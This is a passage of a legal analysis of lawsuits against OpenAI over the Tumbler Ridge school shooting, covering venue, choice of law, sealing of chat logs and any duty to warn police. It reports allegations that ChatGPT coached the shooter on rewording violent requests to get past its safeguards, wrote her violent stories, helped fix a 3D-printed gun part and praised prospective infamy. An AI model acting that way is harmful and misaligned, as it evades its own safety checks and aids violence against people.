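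OpenAI can reply that a government seeking money is not a neutral judge of where a trial should be. The province is also partly responsible for the families' problem, since, as Lee notes, its legislature could close the gap in the Family Compensation Act. British Columbia sued opioid manufacturers in its own courts, and Sharma has compared that case with this one. It is fair to ask why California jurors should spend weeks on this dispute when the province could change its law to make the case worth bringing in British Columbia.

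OpenAI has already relied on Canadian interests once before Corley, when it cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation in asking her to seal the chat logs. According to Bot Mutiny, she noted that neither the RCMP nor any other British Columbia government body had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. Sealing has a different legal test, but she may take a similar view here of who speaks for British Columbia.

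OpenAI's motion to move the families' cases to Canada was credible when filed, but the province's lawsuit has probably made it harder to win. Corley could in principle grant it and keep the province's suit in California, but OpenAI would then have to defend the same decision in two countries, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

If the judge grants the motion, the plaintiffs can appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which gives trial judges broad discretion on this question. They could also start again in British Columbia, where they would normally have two years from the attack to sue, and longer for children. If she denies the motion, OpenAI generally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

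### OpenAI's opposite argument in Ontario

While OpenAI was asking an American judge to send these cases to Canada, it was also trying to stop a separate lawsuit in Ontario. Several Canadian news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the CBC, had sued it there for copying their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that the alleged conduct had happened outside Canada, according to the law firm page rbs.ca.

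The Ontario judge refused in 2025. Mondaq reports the main reasons: OpenAI had allegedly taken data from Canadian websites, and it had made contracts and offered its products in Ontario. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown the United States to be clearly the more appropriate place for the case. The company did win something, since the judge dismissed the claims against four OpenAI entities. Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, argues that the ruling overlooked leading cases on jurisdiction. But the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). (The Canadian Press is one of the publishers suing.)

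The two positions can be reconciled legally. In Ontario, OpenAI first argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, while in San Francisco nobody disputes jurisdiction and the argument is about convenience. The cases also need different evidence, because a copyright case about training data depends on what OpenAI's engineers copied, while a case about a shooting needs witnesses from the town where it happened.

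OpenAI's two positions are harder to reconcile as a view of what should decide where a case is heard. In Ontario, OpenAI argued that the case belonged where the company had acted. By that reasoning, the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in San Francisco, where, according to Sharma, the company decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs can point this out, but they probably cannot hold OpenAI to its Ontario argument. US courts may stop a party from reversing its position, but they mostly do so when the party won with the earlier one, and OpenAI lost in Ontario.

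The Ontario rulings also make it easier for OpenAI to argue that Canada is an adequate place to sue, because they show that a Canadian court will take a case against the company even over its objection. *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, a summary by the publishers' lawyers, lists OpenAI OpCo, which is also a defendant in the Tumbler Ridge suits, among the six entities still in the Ontario case.

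### California law or British Columbia law?

A court in British Columbia would almost certainly apply its own law, because Canadian courts generally use the law of the place where the injury happened. If the cases stay in San Francisco, it is less certain which law would apply. Corley has to use California's method, which considers each disputed issue separately. The judge first asks whether the two places' rules differ on that issue. If they do, the judge asks whether each place has a genuine interest in having its own rule applied to these facts. If both do, the judge applies the law of the place whose interests would be harmed more if its rule were not applied.

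The choice could change these parts of the case:

| Issue | California | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Strict liability is available | The plaintiff has to prove carelessness |
| Aiding and abetting | A recognised ground for suing | No exact equivalent; courts ask whether the wrongdoers acted together |
| Duty to warn others | Usually needs a special relationship | Depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and the parties closely enough connected, and on public policy |
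| Death of a child | Parents can claim for lost companionship | Parents can recover almost nothing |
| Pain and suffering | No general limit | Limit of about C$475,000 |
| Sharing blame with the shooter | OpenAI pays only its share of damages for non-financial harm | OpenAI could have to pay everything |

The plaintiffs have a helpful precedent on damages. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the defendants wanted to apply a Mexican limit that would have cut a family's claim to less than $2,000 after Hurtado, a Mexican man, died in a car accident in California. California's supreme court refused, reasoning that a country limits damages to protect its own defendants and that Mexico had nothing to gain from protecting Californians against a Mexican family. The same reasoning could apply to British Columbia. Rice suggested to Mach that Canada restrains damages partly because large awards against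 public bodies would come out of public funds, and no Canadian public body is a defendant here. One difference from *Hurtado* is that the Tumbler Ridge victims died in Canada, not California.

OpenAI would probably rely on *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). In that case, a man breathed in asbestos while working near a boiler in Oklahoma, moved to California, and sued the New York company that made the boiler. California's supreme court applied an Oklahoma law that barred the claim, because a state has a strong interest in setting the rules for business done within its borders, including by companies from elsewhere. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in British Columbia, and the shooter used it there. The plaintiffs would answer that OpenAI designed the product and made the June 2025 decision in San Francisco, so California is regulating conduct within its borders.

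Strict product liability is the claim most exposed to this choice. Under British Columbia law it would become another negligence claim.

California law also has a disadvantage for the plaintiffs. Under a 1986 state ballot measure, a careless defendant pays for non-financial harm only in proportion to its share of the fault, and juries can assign most of the fault to a violent attacker. If a jury valued a parent's loss of companionship at $10 million and assigned 80% of the fault to the shooter and 20% to OpenAI, OpenAI would owe $2 million. In British Columbia, a defendant who is partly at fault can be required to pay an innocent victim in full and then try to recover the rest from the others at fault, and the shooter's estate is unlikely to have much. The California rule gives the plaintiffs another reason to accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, because the state's supreme court held in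 *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that intentional wrongdoers cannot use the 1986 rule to reduce what they owe.

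## What did ChatGPT say to the shooter?

The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter, advised her on weapons and helped her avoid a second ban. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively, and that the chatbot refused her requests more than 1,800 times. Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute because the complete chat logs are still sealed. The public has only excerpts that one side or the other chose, and passages that unnamed sources gave to a magazine.

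### The Mother Jones reports

On 24 September 2026, three days after the province sued, the American magazine Mother Jones published a detailed account of the conversations. The magazine did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

The magazine reported that OpenAI closed the first account after the shooter sought advice about mass killings at a famous, real shopping mall. If so, the reviewers in June 2025 had information about a possible target, though not the one she attacked. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her on how to word violent requests to get past its safeguards. "You can still be twisted," it wrote. "Just be clever about it." After she reworded one question, it reportedly described how deadly a gun would be in a classroom. The line "You can still be twisted" also introduces *How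 ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026), by the Mother Jones reporter Mark Follman, which the British Columbia news site The Tyee published in November.

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, called the account "horrifying", and his office said he had not known of these conversations. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had written to him about the shooter's accounts. The police may have known about the conversations. Asked whether the RCMP had seen them, a spokesperson said only that investigators had used every available legal process to get information from digital platforms, and that every company they asked had complied. Eby, who was campaigning in a provincial election, said criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that companies could more clearly be held accountable for what their AI does.

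OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press. Follman was also still seeking answers from the company, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

Mother Jones published a second report on 19 November, which Owen (2026) summarised in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*. Citing several unnamed sources, Follman reported that in September 2025 the shooter uploaded a photo of a gun part she had 3D-printed, and that ChatGPT called it "super cute" and later helped her with a fault in it. The report also described graphic violent fantasies in which the chatbot took part, according to Joveski (2026) in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*.

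Readers could not check any of this at the time. The amended complaint that became public in December describes the same exchange about the gun part. The plaintiffs and Follman's sources were probably working from the same logs, so this is not independent confirmation, but it makes it unlikely that anyone invented the quotations. OpenAI's reported objection also concerns selection and characterisation, not forgery.

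### OpenAI's request to seal the chats

Court documents in the United States are public by default, so a party must justify keeping one secret. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit said that sealing important filings requires compelling reasons, backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in seeing what its courts do. OpenAI and Altman wanted to seal the conversations quoted in the amended complaints and in the plaintiffs' briefs against moving the cases to Canada. On 3 December, Corley ruled that they had not "met their burden", The Canadian Press reported.

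OpenAI first cited the RCMP's investigation as a reason for secrecy. This concern is reasonable in principle, because published evidence can help suspects prepare and influence what witnesses remember. The RCMP had not ruled out charges as of July, and US prosecutors have since charged someone with conspiring with the shooter. But the police are the best judges of what would harm their investigation, and they had not asked for secrecy.

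OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that limits when a service can disclose the contents of its users' electronic communications. Congress had in mind services such as e-mail, which carry messages between people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to the company's own software. According to Bot Mutiny, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure. The Act allows disclosure when the sender or the intended recipient consents, so OpenAI could consent if it was the recipient of the shooter's messages.

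In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, the Vancouver lawyer Lee (2026) concludes from the ruling that chats are records held by a company, that courts can demand them, and that the company can disclose them at its "sole discretion". She is right that courts can demand them, but her claim about the company's discretion goes further than the ruling. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, so a better argument could succeed in another case. Companies must also follow their own privacy policies and other privacy laws.

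OpenAI's remaining argument relied on British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the company's reference to the law "vague" and noted that no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The shooter had the most obvious interest but was dead.

Corley also thought a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations. The Mother Jones reports had therefore made it harder for OpenAI to keep the rest secret. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, had asked to join the case to argue for unsealing. Corley denied that request as moot, meaning it no longer needed a decision.

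### What is still secret

The order allows redaction of specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. Corley identified one third party's name in the province's complaint.

The plaintiffs requested the redactions about weapons, which suggests that some passages in the logs are specific enough to be dangerous. The redactions do not show whether those passages came from ChatGPT or from the shooter, who could have pasted instructions into the chat.

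The plaintiffs also wanted to redact what they called "potential minor sexual content", but Corley refused. She wrote that a "central issue" in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and that the chatbot had allegedly answered requests for violent sexual fantasies.

The province attached the complete logs to its complaint, but they remain sealed while the two sides negotiate over them. Until at least some of the logs are unsealed, nobody outside the litigation can see what came before and after the passages each side quotes.

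### The conversations before and after the ban

The amended complaint made public on 8 December is 90 pages long, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. Its quotations come from the logs, but the plaintiffs chose them and wrote the surrounding description.

The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year before the attack, ABC News reported. She was 18 when she died, so she was at most 17 when these conversations began. She had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT gave her advice about guns and killing, and wrote a fake news story and a fake Wikipedia entry based on her desire to kill.

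Plaintiff Mark Stacey is the husband of Shannda Aviugana-Durand, the educational assistant who died at the school. His complaint describes stories that ChatGPT wrote in the months before the attack, in which the shooter herself commits gun violence. In one she kills a child, and in another she carries out a mass shooting in a mall. She repeatedly asked for these stories, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026).

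Violent fiction is legal and popular, and a chatbot that refused to write any would be useless to a crime novelist. These stories are more worrying than most because the killer in them was the user, a teenager who kept asking for more. The fake news story and encyclopedia entry are also worrying because some past attackers have said they wanted to be famous, and these texts would have let her read about her fame in advance.

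After OpenAI banned the first account in June 2025, the shooter signed in with the second one. The plaintiffs say that she told ChatGPT her previous account had been deactivated for violent content, and that ChatGPT coached her on disguising such requests to keep "plausible deniability".

This may be the most damaging exchange for OpenAI. Chatbots often have to guess what a user intends, and some wrong guesses are unavoidable, but the plaintiffs say this user told ChatGPT that OpenAI had banned her and why. OpenAI says its system for catching banned users failed to detect her return. Yet her message was on the company's own servers, where an automated system could have found it even if no employee read it.

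The plaintiffs allege that she continued discussing mass murder with ChatGPT for several months. They say it helped her fix the 3D-printed gun part she is thought to have used in the attack, and told her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed a certain number of people. How bad that reply is depends partly on whether it was a line in a story she had asked for, where it would resemble the rest of the fiction, or a direct answer to a question about her own plans, which would make it encouragement.

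The last exchange, titled "School Shooting Timing", took place on 10 February, the day she attacked the school. In it, ChatGPT described when high-profile school shootings tend to happen and explained why attackers choose those times. The plaintiffs say this was its final message to her.

A journalist or a worried parent could ask the same thing and get an unremarkable answer, but that answer looks very different at the end of a year of conversations about mass murder. ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats through its memory feature, which stores details about a user, and OpenAI's filing shows that the shooter believed it held memories of her. The full logs might show whether any of those memories concerned violence. ChatGPT also normally generates a title automatically from the start of a conversation. If it generated this conversation's title, it summarised the subject accurately and still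 answered.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that day, calling the massacre an "unspeakable tragedy" and saying the company would keep working with governments and police. In the statement as ABC News quoted it, he did not dispute any of the quotations.

### OpenAI's account of the chats

OpenAI had first made parts of the shooter's chats public two days earlier, in a court filing on Sunday 6 December, according to *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026). The filing was probably the less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which other outlets dated to 7 December.

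In the motion, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of "selectively" quoting and characterising the conversations. It said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of a 7 December report by the technology site TechCrunch. TechCrunch pointed out that, in making this defence, OpenAI is not necessarily denying that the chatbot wrote what it is accused of writing.

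The two sides also disagree about the effect of updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say the updates made it easier for the shooter to get violent content, while OpenAI says she found ChatGPT less useful afterwards. According to the company, after a run of "safe completions" she complained about the recent updates and said she would switch to a different AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A safe completion is OpenAI's term for a reply that follows its safety rules without necessarily refusing outright, for example by discussing a subject in general terms but leaving out the dangerous details.

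Mekelburg reported some of the messages behind this argument. In October 2025 the shooter asked ChatGPT for a full list of its memories of her, which she planned to pass on to a different chatbot. At least once, she suggested that she was using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to get around OpenAI's safeguards. "Bro grok would've done it," she wrote, complaining that ChatGPT had refused and explaining that she had no messages left on Grok. SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

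These messages are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests and that the refusals annoyed her. They also show that she went back to ChatGPT when she had used up her messages on Grok.

### What the figures can and cannot show

OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals doesn't show how often ChatGPT refused the shooter's violent requests without the number she made. If she made 2,000, ChatGPT refused 90% of them, leaving 200 that it did not refuse. If she made 20,000, it refused 9%, leaving 18,200. Both totals are hypothetical. The total number of messages would help, but it would include harmless ones, such as questions about homework, which don't belong in the refusal rate.

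Even a high refusal rate could be misleading, because people try again. If the shooter asked for something ten times in different words and ChatGPT answered only the last time, it would have refused 90% of her requests and still given her what she wanted. The plaintiffs allege that she learned to reword her requests and that ChatGPT taught her how. A more informative measure would be how often she eventually got an answer to something ChatGPT had first refused.

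The content of the replies that were not refusals matters just as much. They could be warnings, harmless remarks, violent stories or practical help with a weapon. A single reply that gave such help could matter more than hundreds of refusals. Safe completions make the counting harder because a partial answer could count as a refusal, an answer or neither, and OpenAI and the plaintiffs could classify the same reply differently.

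The 1,800 refusals may also hurt OpenAI. Spread evenly over a year, they would come to about five a day. A refusal in a chat does not necessarily alert anyone at the company, because a separate system flags accounts for review. But OpenAI counted the refusals for its motion, so it could presumably have counted them while the shooter was alive. It would help to know how many were on the second account. If most were, ChatGPT was repeatedly refusing requests from the account that OpenAI says it missed.

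The 500 recommendations of professional help have similar problems. They show that ChatGPT often responded as though the shooter needed support, which helps OpenAI if the plaintiffs claim that the chatbot only encouraged her. But a chatbot can suggest a helpline at the end of a reply that otherwise gives the user what she asked for. Some of the 500 replies may also be among the 1,800 refusals, so adding the two figures could count the same reply twice.

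The fall of more than 90% is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. If she had been sending 200 messages a day, she could still have been sending nearly 20 afterwards. The fall would also look larger if measured from her busiest week than from an average month. It came after the exchange about the gun part, if Mother Jones dated that correctly to September 2025, and she still used ChatGPT on the day of the attack. The fall does support OpenAI's claim that the updates made ChatGPT less attractive to her. If they had made violent content easier to get, as the plaintiffs say, it would be odd for her to complain about them and use ChatGPT much less.

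Corley is unlikely to decide the motion to dismiss on these figures, because at that stage a judge must accept the alleged facts as true, whatever totals the defendant offers. The complete logs are a partial exception in the province's suit, because they are attached to the complaint and the judge can read them as part of it. OpenAI can therefore point to the messages around a quotation to show that it is misleading. But in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the Ninth Circuit warned judges against letting defendants use such documents to dispute well-pleaded facts. A dispute over what 1,800 refusals mean would normally wait until discovery, when the plaintiffs' experts could do their own count.

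## Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn the police?

American law does not usually require people to protect each other from someone else's violence. If someone overhears a stranger in a café planning a murder and tells no one, the victim's family has no claim against that person. This rule is an obstacle to the claim over the June 2025 decision, which is that OpenAI failed to call the police.

California recognises some exceptions. A defendant can owe a duty if it has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, or if it took on protecting people and did it carelessly. The rule also does not apply to a defendant whose own conduct helped create the danger.

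Corley, rather than a jury, decides whether a duty exists because that is a question of law, and she can do so on the motion to dismiss. If she finds a duty, a jury could later decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The precedents below would apply if she uses California law rather than British Columbia's.

The two sides have argued mostly about special relationships. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist in a filing of 29 October. Therapists in California sometimes have to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answered that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law". According to Bot Mutiny, it also argued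 that a therapist's duty concerns serious threats against a "readily identifiable person".

McIntyre dates OpenAI's motion to 18 November. By then there were 41 suits, and the plaintiffs included the local school district.

### The Tarasoff case

Stacey's comparison comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff.

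Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes and not to have Poddar confined. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her that October.

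The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to protect her. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

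Psychiatric associations objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The judges replied that the law requires only ordinary professional skill, and that in any case these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing and then failed to warn anyone. On confidentiality, the court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, but thought the lives that other warnings might save justified this.

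This resembles the plaintiffs' account of June 2025, in which two reviewers recommended contacting the Canadian authorities and were overruled. OpenAI disputes that account, but Corley has to assume for now that it is true. On that assumption, the argument that violence is hard to predict does not help OpenAI much.

A less famous part of the ruling favours OpenAI. The parents also sued the campus police, who knew about the threat and had detained Poddar. The California Supreme Court dismissed that claim because the officers had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. So knowing that someone is dangerous and being well placed to warn the victim are not enough to create a duty. The plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI was more like Moore than like the officers.

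### The statute that narrowed the duty

*Tarasoff* alarmed therapists, who feared that juries would blame them for missing signs that looked obvious only afterwards. In 1985 the California legislature responded with what is now section 43.92 of the Civil Code. Under that section, people can sue a psychotherapist for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence only if the patient told the therapist of a serious threat against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who hears such a threat can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

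This removed half of the *Tarasoff* rule. Therapists no longer have to worry about threats they should have noticed, only about threats a patient actually made. (A later amendment, in force since 2013, renamed the duty as one to "protect" instead of to "warn and protect".)

The statute covers only psychotherapists, so by denying that it is one, OpenAI also gives up the statute's protection. If Corley extended *Tarasoff* to OpenAI by analogy, she could in theory apply the broader 1976 version, under which the company might be liable for a danger it should have noticed. That would help the plaintiffs with the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about. But it would be odd for a software company's reviewers to owe more to the public than a clinician does, so she would probably adopt the legislature's limits too.

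Institutions can nevertheless owe a wider duty than the therapists who work for them. In 2009 a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had delusions, stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. California's supreme court held in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018) that a university has a special relationship with its students during classes. An appeals court then threw out the claim against a campus psychologist under section 43.92, because the attacker had not told her of a threat against an identifiable victim, but let the claim against the university continue. This case is difficult to use against OpenAI because Rosen was the university's own student, while the children at Tumbler Ridge were not in OpenAI's care.

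### The threat against an unnamed child

The worst precedent for the plaintiffs is the Supreme Court of California's *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had custody of a juvenile offender, James F., and allegedly knew that he had "extremely dangerous and violent propensities regarding young children". He had said that if released he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county released him to his mother on temporary leave and told nobody about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

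The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, local parents or James's mother. The court held that the county had no duty to warn any of them. James had threatened an unspecified member of a group, so the majority distinguished two earlier cases in which a particular woman was in danger. In *Tarasoff*, Poddar had threatened one identifiable woman. In *Johnson v. State* (1968), the state had endangered a woman by placing a teenager with "homicidal tendencies" in her home without telling her.

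The majority was also worried about the number of offenders involved. California had 315,143 people on probation in 1977, and 18–20% of parolees nationally failed on parole within a year, though often without violence. The majority thought general warnings would stigmatise released offenders and do little to protect neighbours who already locked their doors.

The Supreme Court of California quoted a calculation that shows why predicting violence is difficult. Suppose one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test sorts killers from everyone else with 95% accuracy. If 100,000 people take it, the test picks out 95 of the 100 killers, along with 4,995 harmless people. Fewer than 2% of the people it picks out are killers. The proportion of ChatGPT users who will kill someone must be far smaller than one in 1,000, so an automated flag with the same accuracy would be wrong even more often. But the calculation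 was originally used to argue against locking people up, which is much worse for an innocent person than a conversation with a police officer. The plaintiffs also say that people had read the shooter's chats and taken her seriously.

The county knew at least as much about James as OpenAI allegedly knew about the shooter. It had him in custody, he had threatened children in one neighbourhood, and he carried out the threat within a day. If the county did not have to call the police, it is hard to see why OpenAI would have had to.

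The plaintiffs' best answer is that *Thompson* was about public agencies. The majority relied on the legislature's decision to release offenders on parole and probation, accepting that some would reoffend. California has no comparable policy of letting private companies withhold warnings about dangerous customers.

However, the Ninth Circuit applied *Thompson* to a private company in *Anthia Vu and Hung T. Vu v. The Singer Company* (1983). The case concerned a crime by trainees at a job-training centre that Singer ran, and Singer won. Judge Rothstein complained that *Thompson* took a "myopic view of foreseeability", and agreed with the result only because a federal court deciding a state-law claim has to follow the state's highest court. Unlike OpenAI, Singer was running a government programme, but Corley is bound by *Thompson* for the same reason Rothstein was. She cannot put the question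 to California's supreme court herself, though the Ninth Circuit could on appeal.

### Did OpenAI have a special relationship with the shooter?

California's supreme court set out the current test in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three young athletes, whose coach had sexually abused them, sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The court told judges to handle such claims in this order:

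1. Ask whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or whether something else gave it a duty to protect the victim.
2. If so, ask whether policy considerations are a reason to limit or remove that duty. These come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host had known about.

Under *Brown*, policy considerations can remove a duty but cannot create one. The plaintiffs' most intuitive argument is that a phone call would have been almost no burden to OpenAI and that six people died at the school. That is a policy argument, so Corley should not reach it unless the plaintiffs have first shown a special relationship or another source of duty.

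The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had a special relationship because it was much more than a bystander. Its staff read the shooter's conversations and allegedly judged the threat real, and it had a procedure for reporting users to the police. It also had a continuing relationship with the shooter, who had an account and used the product for more than a year.

The taekwondo case shows why that may not be enough. An appeals court found that USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the coach because it registered coaches and could bar them from competitions. The court found that the Olympic Committee lacked such direct control and so owed the athletes no duty. The supreme court left both results in place. OpenAI could bar the shooter from ChatGPT, and tried to. But banning a user from ChatGPT doesn't keep her away from a school the way barring a coach from competitions keeps him away from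 athletes.

The plaintiffs can reply that Moore had little control over Poddar either. Poddar was a voluntary outpatient who could leave whenever he wanted, and the court still found a duty. But Poddar confided in Moore, whose job included judging how dangerous his patient was. The plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT and the investigations team together filled a similar role. The shooter had reportedly told the chatbot that she was a minor with mental health problems, and OpenAI employed people to assess threats.

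The comparison with Moore is difficult because he both talked with his patient and contacted the police, while OpenAI splits those roles between software and staff. ChatGPT had the long, personal conversations with the shooter, but it is not a person and cannot owe anyone a duty. The reviewers could have called the police, but they never spoke to the shooter, and she may not have known they existed. They read her chats to enforce the company's rules, which makes them look more like a shop's security staff than a therapist.

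How the court treats this division also affects whether messages from the second account count as OpenAI's knowledge. If telling ChatGPT counts as telling OpenAI, the company received everything the shooter typed until the day of the attack. If only what the reviewers knew counts, OpenAI learned nothing more after June 2025.

Either side could cite the 500 recommendations of professional help that OpenAI counted. They suggest that ChatGPT did not claim to be a professional, but also that the shooter often confided in it.

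Altman's own comments are awkward for OpenAI. He said in 2025 that people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that their conversations should perhaps have the same legal confidentiality as therapy. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports a similar comparison by OpenAI's founder. It also reports the response of Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, that confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, which is true for therapists in California. If OpenAI wants the confidentiality that therapists have, it will be harder to explain why it should not also have their obligation to break it. But Altman was talking about what the law should become, and his remarks in an interview do not give OpenAI a therapist's legal duties.

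The Ninth Circuit has also been reluctant to find special relationships between websites and their users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he met on a social networking site. His mother argued that the site should have warned its users about drug dealers. The court found no duty, partly because websites could hardly function if they owed such a duty whenever they helped users communicate. The plaintiffs can distinguish *Dyroff* because that site only passed on messages between people, whereas ChatGPT writes its own. That difference matters more to whether OpenAI created the danger than to whether it had a special relationship with the shooter.

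Under current precedent, OpenAI should win this step. To rule against it, a judge would have to recognise a new kind of special relationship, and federal judges usually leave that to the state's courts.

### The policy considerations

If Corley found a special relationship, she would weigh the *Rowland* factors: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury, how morally blameworthy that conduct was, whether a duty would prevent future harm, what burden the duty would place on defendants and the community, and whether insurance is available.

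Courts apply these factors to a category of cases, not to one defendant, so how a judge defines the category can decide the outcome. A duty covering all AI companies whose users write about violence would be enormously burdensome and produce mostly useless reports. A duty limited to AI companies whose own specialists have concluded that a particular user is a credible threat would apply in far fewer cases, and the company would already have done most of the work of identifying the threat.

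Foreseeability favours the plaintiffs under the narrower description. In another suit, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge suits, because employees had read this user's conversations and discussed calling the police. OpenAI can still point out that eight months passed before the attack, and that most people who describe violence never commit any.

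The connection between OpenAI's conduct and the deaths is weaker, since the shooter herself chose to kill and nobody can be sure what the RCMP would have done with a report. Moral blame depends on why OpenAI decided against calling the police, which is disputed. An honest mistake about a difficult case would not be very blameworthy, but overruling specialists to protect the company's image would be. Insurance is unlikely to matter much for a company of OpenAI's size.

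The last factor is how a duty would affect everyone else, which can outweigh all the others. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman became seriously ill with Covid-19 after her husband allegedly caught it at work. California's supreme court accepted that the harm was foreseeable, but refused to make employers liable to their workers' families, partly because of the many lawsuits that might follow. OpenAI could make a similar argument about a duty covering hundreds of millions of users.

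In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, still argues for a duty, but only for conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. She recognises that false alarms would be common, as the calculation in *Thompson* suggests. She also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to spy on their users and allow governments to misuse what the companies find.

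Lior's main argument for treating AI companies like therapists is that a duty to warn should be easier to justify for them, because a therapist who warns someone breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, while an AI company has usually made a much weaker promise. This is a good reason to think a duty would harm users less than *Tarasoff* harmed patients. But it doesn't establish the special relationship, and the weaker promise may even count against one. Moore's relationship with Poddar was special partly because Poddar could expect him to keep secrets. Lior mentions a proposal to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe users loyalty much as doctors and lawyers owe it to the people they serve. That status would give the plaintiffs a relationship to rely on, but it would also give OpenAI a stronger reason to keep quiet, and courts have not widely adopted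 it.

The article also considers OpenAI's possible objection that if companies have to act only on what they know, they may stop checking for dangerous users. Lior thinks courts would refuse to excuse a company for deliberately ignoring well-known dangers. That seems right for a company that shut down its monitoring to escape liability, but it is less clear for one that never hired human reviewers, which would then be safer from lawsuits than OpenAI.

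OpenAI could also argue that its old threshold for reporting users was close to the standard in federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act lets e-mail providers voluntarily disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and OpenAI reported users only when it saw an imminent risk. But OpenAI would first have to persuade Corley that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which it failed to do in the dispute over sealing.

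A cautious judge might leave the matter to the legislature. In 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but not for users who threaten other people. But the legislature may not have considered threats to others. Judges created the therapists' duty, and the legislature adjusted it nine years later.

Lior calls the OpenAI case "relatively straightforward" because the system flagged the account and people reviewed it. That is a fair description of what the company knew. But the special relationship and the identity of the victims are not straightforward, and the article itself lists the latter as a problem.

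### Is a school or a small town specific enough?

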